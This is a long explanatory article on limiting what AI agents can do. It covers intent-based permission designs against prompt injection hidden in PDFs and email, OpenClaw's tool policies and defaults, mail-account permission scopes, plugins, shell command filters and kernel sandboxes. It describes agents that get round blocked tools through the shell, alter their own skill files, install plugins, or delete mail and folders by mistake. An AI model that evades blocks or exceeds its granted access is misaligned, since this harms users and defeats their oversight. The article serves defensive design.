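IntentCap, another prototype, grants permissions that expire and controls where each detail of an action may come from. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) describe a user who selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract their tables and report the result as one issue in a named GitHub project. Text hidden in a PDF might name a different project. An ordinary rule that lets the agent create issues, as the user asked, would also let it create the issue in that other project.

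IntentCap first labels each piece of text by its source: the user, workflow instructions such as a skill, a tool's definition, or the results of earlier actions. It then records the most the user has authorised, based on the files they selected, the destinations they named and the approvals they gave. Next, a model proposes a *lease*, a short-lived permission for one operation. In the example, the lease allows one issue in the named project, with text taken from the PDFs.

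A fixed program with no language model in it checks the lease before the agent acts. Each detail must come from the source allowed to supply it, and the lease may permit less than the user authorised but never more. The PDFs may supply the text of the issue, but only the user may supply the project's name. If the model proposes the project named in the hidden text, the program finds no matching words from the user and rejects the request. The lease expires once the agent has created the issue.

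Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing test sets, and IntentCap accepted none of the unsafe ones. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, so most of the protection seems to come from keeping the sources separate. But these were recorded events, and Zheng and colleagues left it to future work to test live attacks and attacks designed to fool the labelling, and to measure the delay that checking adds.

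IntentCap also makes more work for the user. It relies on selections and named destinations, so a request like "deal with my email" gives it very little basis for granting authority. An assistant replying to the landlord would normally take the address from the landlord's message, but under IntentCap the user would probably have to select the address or the conversation first. The prototype also gives no authority to text whose origin is unclear, such as a document the user pastes in.

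*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such systems on wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as on the attacks they stop. Neither prototype has been tested on all four measures.

### When the needed permissions arrive with the data

An obvious objection to settling permissions first is that people use agents because they don't know every step in advance. *Trident* (2026), a design that uses three language models, illustrates this with email requests. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" specifies a single action, but "Do what Jane's email says" specifies none, and no policy can always distinguish what the user meant from what an attacker wrote. Many useful requests lie in between, such as asking an agent to pay a caterer's emailed invoice from the team account. The agent has to read the email to find out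 whom to pay and how much.

More optimistically, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can compute an agent's permissions when someone assigns the work, because the task arrives as text that software can read. That seems right for the message to Jane, but software can't get the caterer's bank details from the user's request because they aren't in it.

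Even with full information, there may be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the permissions an agent needs depend on which plan it chooses, and a less intrusive plan may work equally well. The permissions a service offers can also force a choice between minimal sets. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found no unique smallest set for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Outlook mail and other Microsoft services, and for 3% to 4% on Google's services. For example, to read one project's description in Google's BigQuery database service, an agent needs either a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which can change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565. Which is safer depends on whether the user worries more about damage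 or disclosure.

Trident fixes the form of a rule before the agent reads any untrusted text and fills in the details later. One model writes the rules from the user's request alone, another reads the email but has no permissions, and a third plans the actions without seeing the email's text. A fixed program checks what all three produce. For the caterer, the rule might allow one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's supplier records. The email can influence which supplier the agent pays, but it cannot introduce a new bank account. Similarly, a rule can allow a reply only to the message's sender, at the address the mail server recorded.

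Trident also limits how much the email can steer the plan. The planner may ask questions with a fixed set of answers, and each answer uses up part of a budget of bits. A yes or no uses one bit, and a choice among three suppliers uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58. With a budget of ten bits, an attacker could steer the agent among at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, courses of action. The limit doesn't guarantee that each course is harmless, so the payment rules are still necessary.

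If the agent needs to do something the task's rules don't allow, Trident asks the user, unless the action also breaks an outer set of rules that nobody can change during the task. On 45 tasks of this kind, it completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model, and no tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the requests. The tests used older models because newer ones resist the attacks in such benchmarks. In an office, an administrator would write the outer rules and keep the supplier records. On a personal computer, the user would have to do both or rely on the agent's maker.

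Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a looser arrangement. The agent starts with very little access and temporarily gets more when it needs it, within bounds set by the owner. More powerful permissions use more of a limited budget, and the agent can see how much each one uses when it chooses a plan. An email assistant that has to save a summary could get permission to write one file and then give it up. The proposal builds on older work in access control, and it still needs an owner to set sensible bounds and decide sensibly how much of the budget each permission uses.

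### When a model writes the rules

Most people would rather type a sentence than fill in a table, so a model will often write the first draft of the rules. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes AuthBench, a test in which models predict a task's permissions before it starts. Leading models left out access that the task needed and granted access that it didn't. A stricter model would grant less unneeded access but leave out more of what the task needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) therefore rejects the idea that authority is a single adjustable level.

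Automatic tests may miss these errors because a rule that grants too much access can still be valid code. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a written rule that lets someone see only a patient's identifier, while the translated version opens the whole record. Developers working on an earlier translation system, Text2NGAC, planted such errors in correct policies, and their five tests caught only 9.2% of them. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) finds that interpreting the original sentence is harder than writing the code.

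A safer method is to have the model fill in a small fixed form and have ordinary software produce the rules from it. This prevents malformed rules and makes it easier to check that they allow no more than a set of outer rules does. Trident runs this check before the task starts and rejects any draft that fails. But a draft can pass and still not match the request, so the user has to review it too. AC4A helps by displaying the active permissions as plain sentences. If a model turned "tidy my inbox" into permission to delete mail, an automatic check might well accept it, but a user reading a table of nine rows would have a good chance of noticing the word "delete".

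## Choosing tools, accounts and add-ons

Someone has to turn a table of permissions into settings, and an agent's settings rarely match the table's rows. The user can usually switch whole tools on or off, connect a whole mail account, and install add-ons that bring their own tools. OpenClaw is a good example because its developers document these choices at length, including how a restricted set-up can lose its restrictions.

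### Three controls in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* distinguishes three controls that are easy to confuse.

The sandbox setting decides whether tools run inside a sandbox or directly on the user's computer, the *host*. The user can sandbox every session (a session is one continuing conversation with an agent), no sessions, or all except the main one. The last option confuses people when a tool works in their own chat but fails in a group chat. Another setting gives tools in the sandbox read-only access to the agent's workspace, read and write access, or no access. If the user shares another folder with the sandbox, tools inside can change its files unless the user marks the folder read-only.

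The tool policy determines which tools the agent has. It starts from a *profile*, a named list of tools, which the user can adjust with allow and deny lists. A deny entry always overrides an allow entry, and once the allow list has any entries, OpenClaw blocks every tool that isn't on it. The policy matches only tool names, so denying the file-writing tools does not stop the agent from writing files through the shell. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, denying "write" also does not deny a separate tool that changes files by applying patches, so a user who wants to block both has to deny the whole group of file tools.

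The third control, "elevated", lets a sandboxed session run shell commands on the host. In its fullest form, it also skips the approval prompts. It applies only to the shell and can't allow a tool that the policy denies.

None of these controls can replace another. For example, a sandboxed assistant can still send messages if it has a messaging tool.

### The "messaging" baseline

OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* provides a restrictive configuration to start from, with the advice to turn tools back on selectively for agents the user trusts. In plain words, its lines do the following:

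| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Gateway: local only | The gateway, OpenClaw's central program, accepts connections only from the same computer |
| Gateway: token | Anything that connects must present a long random password |
| Direct messages: one session per sender | Each person on each chat service gets a separate conversation, so one person's messages don't appear in another's |
| Profile: "messaging" | The agent starts with tools for sending messages and viewing sessions |
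| Deny list | Removes the shell, the file tools, scheduled jobs, gateway management, and the tools for starting other sessions or writing to them |
| Files: workspace only | If someone turns the file tools back on, they stay inside the workspace |
| Shell: deny, always ask | OpenClaw refuses commands on the host, and would ask about each one if someone lifted the refusal |
| Elevated: off | No session can use the exception to the sandbox |
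| Session visibility: "agent" | The agent can view only its own sessions |
| Agent-to-agent access: off | Agents can't use the session tools on each other |
| WhatsApp: pairing and mentions | An unknown sender gets a code and the agent ignores them until the user approves it; in groups, the agent answers only when someone mentions it |

Some of these lines deny shell and file tools that the "messaging" profile already leaves out. The deny entries still apply if someone later switches to a broader profile or adds a tool to the allow list by mistake. As a safeguard against one such mistake, OpenClaw does not turn on the shell under a restrictive profile just because the user has filled in some settings for it. The user has to grant the tool explicitly.

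The deny list leaves the agent with four tools. One sends messages through the connected chat services, and the others list sessions, read their history and report a session's status. None of them can search a mailbox or archive an email, so a user who wants help with email has to add a tool straight away, usually from an add-on. The baseline can't control how much that add-on will be able to do.

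The messaging tool also lets an agent send to other conversations and through other chat services by default, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. For example, a session in the web chat could post to a Discord channel. Existing installations adopt this default when they upgrade, unless the user has set the option to false. The baseline leaves the option unset, so a user who wants to keep replies in the original conversation has to change two more settings.

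Pairing controls who can start the agent, but it does not filter out prompt injection in the quoted messages, forwarded mail, attachments and web pages the agent then reads.

### Defaults that changed during 2026

Users who never open the settings get the defaults, which moved back and forth in 2026. In *feat(onboarding)!: default tools profile to messaging*, OpenClaw's developers stopped giving new local installations broad coding and system tools. CoClaw (2026), an independent site about the project, dates that release to 3 March. According to CoClaw, one user soon complained that the agent had lost its shell and file tools and could only chat, and another found that it couldn't read a workspace file because the reading tool was unavailable.

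The developers then changed the default to "coding" so that, according to OpenClaw's *fix*, new set-ups would keep the file and shell tools without needing the unrestricted "full" profile. By May, "coding" was the documented default for new local installations. It includes the file tools, the shell, web search, page fetching, scheduled jobs and session tools, but not browser control. OpenClaw keeps any profile the user has already set, so two people running the same version may have quite different agents, depending on when they installed it.

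The default for viewing sessions also changed. In February 2026, a security fix described in OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) limited an agent's session tools to the current session and any sessions it had started. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* now lists all sessions as the default. With that default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read and message every other agent's sessions, including transcripts of conversations with other users. Setting up one agent for email and another for coding therefore doesn't separate them unless the user also changes this setting, as the baseline does.

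OpenClaw's developers justify its permissive defaults by assuming that each gateway serves one trusted operator, or a team whose members trust each other. They call running host commands without approval prompts "intentional UX" and do not treat it as a vulnerability in itself. Sandboxing is also optional. The developers offer a mode in which a model reviews commands, and they consider it a better fit for companies, but they say, "We are not forcing that switch yet."

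OpenClaw's *Security* nevertheless describes the defaults as conservative. That is fair for access to the agent, because the gateway normally accepts only local connections and most chat services require pairing. But the defaults place few limits on what the agent can do once someone has access. They make sense if the main danger is a stranger giving the agent orders, but do much less for someone like Yue, who was the trusted operator of her own agent when it cleared out her inbox. The developers advise users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage it could do, which is hard to reconcile with giving it an unsandboxed shell by default.

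### How a restricted agent gains reach

OpenClaw's audit command looks for the risky settings listed in its *Security audit checks*. Three of the warnings are about limits that exist in the settings but don't apply to the agent the user intended.

A user can set the "minimal" profile, which allows only a status check, for the whole installation, but a profile set for an individual agent overrides it. If the user gives one agent the "coding" profile for a weekend project and later connects the same agent to a mailbox, the agent that handles the mail has a shell even though the global setting is still "minimal".

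An agent can also still reach tools from plugins when the tool policy is permissive. A plugin is an add-on that can supply tools, skills, chat services and other functions, so installing one for a single feature may give the agent several new tools. The audit also warns if plugins are present and the user has not listed which to allow.

The sandbox warning is perhaps the easiest to miss. A user can write detailed sandbox settings while the sandbox mode is "off", and the tools will then run on the host. Nothing appears broken, and the agent probably works better than it would in a sandbox because nothing blocks it.

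The audit also flags agents that can't use file tools but can still use the shell, and command blocklists that have no effect because OpenClaw matches only exact command names. It can't fix any of these problems automatically. If the user suppresses findings, the audit reports only that its output may be incomplete. A separate inspection command is more useful for checking a particular agent because it shows whether the session is in a sandbox and which tool rules apply there.

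An agent can sometimes change the installation it runs on. Under OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, a session with Full Access can request lasting changes, such as installing a plugin, and OpenClaw makes the permitted ones without asking the user. This can happen even if the user has denied the agent direct use of the shell and file-editing tools, and the new plugin may then run code on the host. Setting "autoApproveChanges" to false restores human review, and the agent cannot undo this without a person's approval.

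An agent can have access to a forbidden tool even when every line of the user's configuration is correct. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) describes how OpenClaw filtered its core tools according to the user's policy and then added tools from bundled MCP servers, so a tool could remain available even though the profile or deny list should have removed it. The flaw, rated medium severity in the advisory, affected only installations that had such a server and a policy against its tools. Version 2026.4.20 fixed it.

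The documentation isn't always reliable about defaults either. One OpenClaw page says the patch tool is confined to the workspace by default, while another says it can change files outside the workspace when it runs on the host. Users who care whether the tool is confined should set the option explicitly.

### What a mail account grant permits

An email assistant also needs access to the account. With Gmail or Outlook, the user normally signs in on the provider's page and approves a list of permissions. The provider then issues a *token*, a string of characters that the mail tool sends with each request. Google or Microsoft checks the token on its own servers, so neither the model nor a mistake in the harness can make the token allow more than the user approved. This is one of the firmest limits an agent can have, but the available permissions don't match what most people want to allow.

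Google's list of Gmail permissions and Microsoft's list for Graph, its interface to Outlook mail, divide the work differently:

| What the user wants to allow | Narrowest usual Gmail permission | Narrowest usual Outlook permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | `gmail.readonly`: reads the whole mailbox | `Mail.Read`: reads the whole mailbox |
| Write drafts | `gmail.compose`: also sends mail | `Mail.ReadWrite`: also reads, moves and deletes mail |
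| Send mail | `gmail.send`: cannot read mail | `Mail.Send`: cannot read mail |
| Archive mail | `gmail.modify`: also reads, sends and moves mail to the trash | `Mail.ReadWrite`: also reads and deletes mail |

Neither Gmail nor Outlook offers permissions that let an assistant read messages and draft replies but never send or delete anything. On Gmail, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` together allow reading and drafting without the power to delete received mail, but they also let the assistant send. On Outlook, `Mail.ReadWrite` allows reading and drafting without sending, but it also lets the assistant delete. A user who wants only reading and drafting therefore has to accept the risk of unwanted messages on Gmail or lost messages on Outlook.

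Archiving causes a similar problem because Gmail archives a message by removing its inbox label, and the permission to change labels also allows moving messages to the trash. Immediate permanent deletion requires Google's broadest permission, full access to the mailbox. That difference is valuable because a user can usually recover mail from the trash if they notice in time. But mail programs that connect through IMAP, an older standard for reading mail, need the full-access permission on Gmail even if they only display messages.

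These permissions also apply to the whole mailbox, so a user can't use them to limit the assistant to the inbox, the last 90 days or messages from the landlord. Both providers have a narrower permission that reveals message headers without the text, which may be enough for sorting mail by sender but not for answering it.

The mail tool has to supply the missing limits. It can hold a token that permits sending but let the model only search mail, read it and save drafts. The model then can't send mail through that tool, but the limit fails if the agent can obtain the token and use it another way, such as through a shell. The tool's own code also has to enforce any limit on dates or folders, and the user has to trust that it does.

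Some jobs need only narrow access. A read-only token would have been enough for the suggestions Yue asked for. A read-only assistant can also write a reply in the chat window for the user to copy into their mail program. This is less convenient than a finished draft, but the provider would enforce the read-only limit even if the agent ignored or lost its instructions.

Another option is to give the assistant its own account. OpenClaw recommends a separate phone number for an assistant on WhatsApp, Signal or Telegram, so that personal conversations stay private. For email, the user can create a mailbox for the assistant and forward only the messages it should handle. The assistant can then have broad permissions in that mailbox without access to the main account. But it can't search old correspondence, and its replies come from a different address, which may confuse recipients.

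### Why a mailbox reaches other accounts

Most websites let people reset a forgotten password by email. The site sends a link to the registered address and treats whoever opens it as the account's owner. Some sites email a sign-in code instead of asking for a password. Anyone who can read the mailbox may therefore be able to take over the accounts that rely on it, including shopping accounts with saved payment cards and sometimes other mailboxes.

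An agent with read-only access to mail can still see password reset links and codes, because they are in the text of the messages. To do harm with a reset link, it needs a second ability, such as opening web pages or sending text to someone else. Each tool might seem reasonable to a user on its own, but a tool that reads mail and a tool that opens pages together give the agent a way into accounts that the user never connected to it.

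Two-step sign-in helps if the second step uses something outside the mailbox, such as a phone app or a security key, but it adds little if the site emails the code to the same address. Moving password-reset messages to another folder doesn't help much either, since the standard mail permissions cover every folder. A mail tool could withhold messages from known reset senders, but it would have to recognise them all.

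A more dependable fix is to use a separate address for account recovery that the assistant can't access. The user has to change the registered address on each important site, starting with the bank, the password manager and the main email account. This takes a tedious afternoon, but the protection then doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. For a user who won't do it, the forwarded mailbox gives much the same protection if its rule selects which messages to forward. A rule that forwards everything except password resets would again have to recognise every reset message.

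### MCP servers and plugins

The mail tool often comes from an MCP server, which has its own token and list of tools. The user may have installed the server just to search mail, but if it also includes tools for sending and deleting, the agent gets those too unless the harness removes them.

OpenClaw can remove MCP tools from a sandboxed session, so the user has to allow them in the sandbox's own tool policy before the agent can use them. The user can allow a single tool by name, or use a pattern that covers everything from one server. The pattern is quicker, but it also allows tools the user hasn't looked at and any that the server's developer adds later. For the email assistant, naming the search, reading and drafting tools one by one makes more sense.

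The tool policy controls which of an add-on's tools the model can call, but not what the add-on's own code does. OpenClaw's plugins run inside the same process as the gateway, and the developers tell users to treat them as trusted code. A plugin's author could give it a single harmless-looking tool and still have its code read files or make network connections without the model calling anything. Limits on the agent don't prevent this, so the user has to rely on the plugin's author.

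OpenClaw has also changed how it checks new plugins. In May 2026 its documentation described a built-in scan that looked for dangerous code before installation and blocked critical findings by default. According to later documentation, OpenClaw no longer has this built-in blocking. Users can supply their own installation check, and the deeper audit scans code that is already installed. That scan reads at most 500 source files per plugin and skips files larger than 1 MiB, so a clean result covers only the files it read. OpenClaw treats ClawHub, its catalogue of add-ons, as a trusted source and warns before installing from most other new sources.

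The audit warns about plugins whose installation records don't specify an exact version, because an update can then replace code that the user has reviewed. The developers recommend choosing an exact version and inspecting the unpacked code before enabling it. Few people who want help with their inbox will read a plugin's source code, so for them the practical advice is to install fewer add-ons and remove the ones they no longer use.

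### Skills, and the tools that models choose

An agent with a shell can carry out most of what a skill describes without any new permission, so a skill that contains only text may not be safer than a plugin. For example, a skill for tidying attachments could lead the agent to search every folder in the user's account, if its tools allow it.

Skills can also change while the agent is working. OpenClaw watches the skill files and loads a changed version at the agent's next turn, so an agent that can write to the skill folders can alter its own later instructions. OpenClaw's developers advise users to restrict who can modify those folders. A list of approved skills doesn't prevent an agent from using MCP servers that its shell can reach directly, and the audit warns when a setup has such a list but still allows that access.

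SkillScope measured how often skills lead agents to do more than a task needs. Of 16,743 user tasks, 7,033 (42%) triggered over-privileged behaviour. That share is high, but it doesn't measure damage, because an unnecessary action can be harmless. It also depends on how strictly one defines the task, since a strict standard, like OverAct's, will count some help that users would welcome. The share of skills at fault may differ, since one popular skill could account for many tasks.

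FORTIS found that models chose stronger tools than their tasks needed. An agent with both a read-only mail tool and a full one may therefore use the full one even to look something up. OverAct's finding about spare tools suggests the same risk. Adding a safer tool achieves little unless the user also removes the stronger one.

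## Restricting shell commands

The shell is the most powerful tool most agents have, and leaving it on can undo careful restrictions on all the others. A harness can enforce rules on its own file tools because it knows which file each call will read or change, but those rules don't apply to programs that a shell command starts. Zhong and colleagues call this gap the *shell loophole*, and it is the most common safeguard failure in their reports.

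### A blocked read tool

Suppose a coding agent works in a folder that contains a file of passwords, and the user denies the reading tool access to that file. The harness blocks the agent when it tries to read the file with that tool. But if the agent uses the shell to run `cat`, a small program on Macs and Linux computers that prints a file's contents, the operating system checks only whether the user's account may read the file, which it may. The harness then adds the output, including the passwords, to the prompt. This can happen without an attacker, because printing the file is an ordinary next step for a model after the reading tool fails.

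When the developer Pete Freitag described Claude Code, a rule against reading a file covered only the built-in tools, although by default the harness still asked the user before running most shell commands. By May 2026 such rules also covered `cat` and other file commands that Claude Code recognises. This blocks the most obvious way to read a protected file, but Anthropic has to recognise each command in advance, and many programs can read files. The rules still don't cover a script that opens files itself, or a command that searches a whole folder without naming the file. Anthropic recommends the sandbox to anyone who needs the rule to hold for every program.

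Agents have a shell because built-in tools offer only a fixed set of operations. Running a project's tests or converting a document usually requires starting another program. Zhong and colleagues note that some recent designs drop the built-in tools and give the agent only a shell.

### How a filter matches a command

Most harnesses therefore add a *filter*, which compares a command's text with a list of patterns. Depending on which pattern matches, the harness runs the command, refuses it or asks the user.

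The simplest pattern is a prefix. OpenAI's *Rules* gives the example of `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed change on GitHub. A Codex rule with that prefix matches any command that starts with those words, but not one with another option between them. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, use wildcards, where an asterisk stands for any text. In Claude Code, `git log *` covers the command that lists a project's history, while `git *` covers everything git can do, including discarding work. The space matters too, since `ls *` matches only the program `ls`, while `ls*` also matches the unrelated program `lsof`. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, and Copilot in Microsoft's editor VS Code accept regular expressions, a compact notation for describing text. A regular expression can, for example, require a certain option anywhere in the command.

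One line can contain several commands, so a filter that checked only the beginning would miss the rest. Codex splits simple lines into separate commands and applies the strictest result. If a line uses more complex shell features, Codex treats it as a single unit, so a rule that allows one plain command won't match it. Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters. OpenCode returns an error instead of running a line it can't analyse. These designs are sensible because an unclear command leads to a question or a refusal.

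Harnesses differ in which rule they apply when two match. Claude Code checks deny rules first, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broader deny rule. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, the last matching rule applies, so swapping two lines can turn a refusal into permission. Gemini CLI uses priority numbers. Copying a list of rules from one product to another may therefore change which commands are allowed.

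Software that translates rules between harnesses only partly solves this. TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)*, documentation for a set of open-source programming libraries, says that its translator skips any rule a harness can't express and prints a warning. With Codex, a list that forbids certain commands and allows all others isn't enforced at all.

### Why text does not determine effect

A filter checks a command's name, but the user wants to control its effect, and many commands can have the same effect. A denylist meant to prevent file deletion has to cover several standard programs, the deletion functions of every common programming language, and other programs that delete files as a side effect.

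The same command can also have many effects, depending on its arguments, its settings and the files it reads. Some programs exist only to start other programs, so a wildcard rule that allows one of them allows whatever it starts. Claude Code prevents wildcard rules from approving some of these programs, but not all of them. For the rest, Anthropic advises users to write a rule that names both the program and the command it may start.

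Test and build commands are harder to restrict because a coding agent needs them constantly. Alderson points out in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* that these commands run project code, which the agent can edit. A rule that allows "run the tests" therefore lets the agent run anything it writes into a test. Alderson doesn't expect malice, but a model trying to finish a job may write code that does more than the user intended. The filter wouldn't catch this because the command would be the same.

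*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a study that found 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 denylists published on GitHub to be fragile, depending on the class of bypass. This is strong evidence against relying on denylists to stop an attacker. It is weaker evidence against using them to prevent accidents, because a list that is easy to bypass deliberately can still block the command a careless agent is most likely to write.

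### Six harnesses compared

Zhong and colleagues compared the safeguards of six harnesses. The second column of the table covers built-in file tools used outside the project folder, and the others cover the shell.

| Harness | File tools outside the project | Default shell rules | User's own shell rules | Shell sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | About 150 | Wildcard | Optional |
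| Codex CLI | Ask to read, refuse to write | 120 | Prefix | On, but can rerun commands outside |
| OpenCode | Ask | 10 | Wildcard | None |
| Gemini CLI | Refuse | 75 | Regular expression | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | None | Wildcard, can only allow | On, but can rerun commands outside |
| VS Code Copilot | Refuse | 122 | Regular expression, cannot ask | Optional |

The number of rules is a poor measure of safety. Copilot's filter had about 5,600 lines of code but still worked by matching text. Cursor had no default rules but ran shell commands in a sandbox, which arguably protected its users better than a long list of rules would have. OpenCode had the weakest combination, with ten rules and no sandbox.

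Several entries no longer match the products' documentation. According to its earlier documentation, OpenCode asked before accessing folders outside the project. It now allows this by default, along with every shell command it can analyse, though it still asks before reading files whose names suggest that they hold passwords and other settings. OpenCode also comes with a planning agent that isn't allowed to edit files outside a folder for plans. A user could easily assume that this agent can't change the project, but none of the rules listed for it deny it the shell.

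*Run Modes* dates Auto-review, Cursor's new recommended default, to 29 May 2026. In this mode, commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, other commands run in the sandbox if they can, and a model reviews the rest. A separate protection stops the agent from deleting files automatically, including with the usual shell command. The agent can still read files outside the project without asking, unless the user chooses a stricter setting added in October.

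Zhong and colleagues reported that Copilot users could not write a rule that made it ask before running a command. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* now describes rules that can allow a command or require Copilot to ask, but can't block it. Setting a command to "false" only makes Copilot ask for approval, and it may not do even that, because it can approve a read-only or sandboxed command without consulting the user's rules. Microsoft calls the matching of commands to rules "best effort".

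Codex's rules now control which commands may run outside the sandbox, and OpenAI labels these rules experimental. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned in April 2026 that Codex could read most files on a computer regardless of the configuration, so at that time users could not rely on the rules or the sandbox to keep a file private.

Gemini CLI matters less to home users than it did. It stopped serving individual accounts on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, which directs those users to Google's Antigravity products.

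### Rules that do nothing

A filter can also fail because the user's rule never applies. Claude Code accepts a rule that names the Write tool and a folder, but ignores it because it checks file changes only against rules for Edit. A path that begins with a single slash normally starts at the top of the disk, but in Claude Code's rules it starts from a different folder.

Google's *Policy engine* warns that rules stored in a project folder have no effect in Gemini CLI, and that an underscore in an MCP server's name can make rules about that server fail silently. In a March 2026 forum thread, *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a reply to a Cursor user confirmed that the allowlist didn't apply in sandbox mode. The sandbox was supposed to replace the allowlist, but the settings page made the list look active.

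On a personal installation of Claude Code, with no organisation-managed settings and no business login, an add-on called a *mod* can approve a command that the user's rules deny. Users who rely on deny rules therefore need to know which mods they have installed.

### No shell, a short allowlist or a sandbox

Denying the whole shell is much more reliable than denying particular commands, because it doesn't depend on a filter correctly matching command text. When the shell is denied, both Gemini CLI and Claude Code hide the tool from the model. Anthropic applies the same rule in Cowork, where the shell tool has a different name. Claude Code has separate rules for PowerShell, a Windows shell, so a Windows user should check both sets.

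An email assistant loses very little without shell access. It can still search mail and write drafts with its mail tools, but it can't run a script to convert an attachment or count a few thousand messages. The user can do those jobs by hand or add a tool that does only one of them. The user also has to check for add-ons that run their own commands, since these would bring the problem back. A coding agent loses far more. It can edit files but can't build the program or run the tests, so the user has to do both and paste the errors into the conversation.

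A short allowlist suits someone who wants an agent to run a few repeated commands without asking. For a coding agent, these might show the project's history, build the program and run the tests. The agent stops whenever it needs any other command, which can happen often on an unfamiliar project. The list also restricts the agent less than it appears to, because the build and test commands run code that the agent can change.

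Allowlists also tend to grow. Zhong and colleagues show Codex asking permission to replace one word in one file and offering not to ask about that editing command again. A user who accepts has allowed the same command to edit other files.

An allowlist of shell commands is usually a poor fit for an email assistant. A rule that permits one exact conversion command stops matching when the attachment's name changes, and a wildcard in place of the name would also match other arguments. A dedicated conversion tool can check that the file is in the attachments folder before opening it.

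The remaining option is to allow most commands but run them in a sandbox, which limits their effects however they are written. This is generally the best choice for a coding agent, because nobody can list in advance every command a programming job will need. A sandbox takes work to set up, and some builds and tests fail inside it. The harness may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, where the filter and the user's judgement are again the main protection. An email assistant rarely needs a shell, so sandboxing one for it is hard to justify.

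### Filters as a guard against accidents

There is still a good case for keeping filters, especially against a few disastrous commands. Even in the Claude Code mode that skips all other permission prompts, the harness prompts the user before running a command that would delete the whole disk or the user's home folder. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* calls this a "circuit breaker against model error". The code editor Zed has similar built-in protections, and its *Tool Permissions* says users can't override them. A lecture from UT Austin likewise describes patterns that deny commands as "guardrails against accidents".

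An agent that makes a mistake has no reason to disguise the command, so it will probably write it in the usual form, which a filter is most likely to match. Mistakes were far more common than attacks in the 290 reports. A short denylist takes almost no resources to run and rarely interrupts useful work, because it blocks actions that users almost never want, such as erasing a home folder.

Some accidents will still get past a filter. The agent that wiped a drive through misplaced quotation marks would have been stopped only if the filter interpreted the faulty text the same way the shell did. Whether a filter would have caught GPT-5.6 deleting home folders depends on how the model wrote the command.

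When the harness blocks a command, a model that issued it by mistake may stop, but one still trying to finish the task may try another command with the same effect. Codex and Gemini CLI let the user attach an explanation to a refusal, and OpenAI suggests using it to name an acceptable alternative. For a rule against deletion, the explanation could tell the agent to list the files and let the user delete them. This gives a cooperative agent a way to continue, but it is only an instruction, which the agent could ignore.

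## Isolating the agent's files and processes

To open a file, a program must send a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A command filter checks only a command's text, but the kernel handles every request made by the command and any program it starts. A sandbox that works through the kernel can therefore limit what a command does, however the agent words it.

Sandboxes were used for other programs before AI agents existed. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) gives the example of a game from an unknown developer, which can run in a sandbox with little risk to the rest of the system. An agent is harder to isolate than a game, which rarely needs the user's documents. The agent needs some of the user's files for its work, and often the programs on the computer as well, so its sandbox has to allow access to them.

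### Operating-system sandboxes

The lightest kind of sandbox attaches extra rules to a *process*, which is a running program. The kernel checks each request the process makes against these rules as well as the account's ordinary permissions. Launching another program doesn't remove the rules, because anything the process starts inherits them.

On a Mac, the sandboxing mechanism is Seatbelt, which is part of macOS and needs no set-up (*Codex CLI on Windows*, 2026). The harness gives Seatbelt a list of rules that allow or deny operations such as reading a folder or opening a network connection. Whoever writes the list also decides whether to allow operations it doesn't mention, and allowing them makes the sandbox much weaker than denying them.

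Linux divides the job among several mechanisms. Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, containing only the folders the harness chooses, and the harness also decides which of those the process can change. Landlock lets a program permanently give up its rights to parts of the disk, for itself and for everything it starts, without changing its view of the file system. Seccomp blocks whole types of kernel request that ordinary programs rarely need, which leaves less of the kernel open to attack. But it can't tell one file name from another, so it can't protect a particular folder. Claude Code uses bubblewrap on Linux, while Codex combines all three.

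On Windows, OpenAI built a sandbox for Codex from features that normally keep one person's account separate from another's. Every program carries a token that identifies the account it runs for, and every file has a list of the accounts that may use it. OpenAI prefers to run the agent's commands under separate accounts with few rights, but Codex also has a fallback mode that runs them with a restricted version of the user's own token. According to InfoQ (2026), one of the separate accounts is for offline work and the other is for online work, and firewall rules control network access. These accounts give the agent's commands an identity separate from the user's, which personal computers normally lack. Whether a command can open a file then depends on what the file's list grants to the command's account.

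All these sandboxes share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. More commonly, the default rules can be too loose. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. But according to Anthropic, they can still read files elsewhere unless someone turns on a setting that hides those files. The defaults therefore protect well against deleted files, but much less against a script that reads private files such as tax returns.

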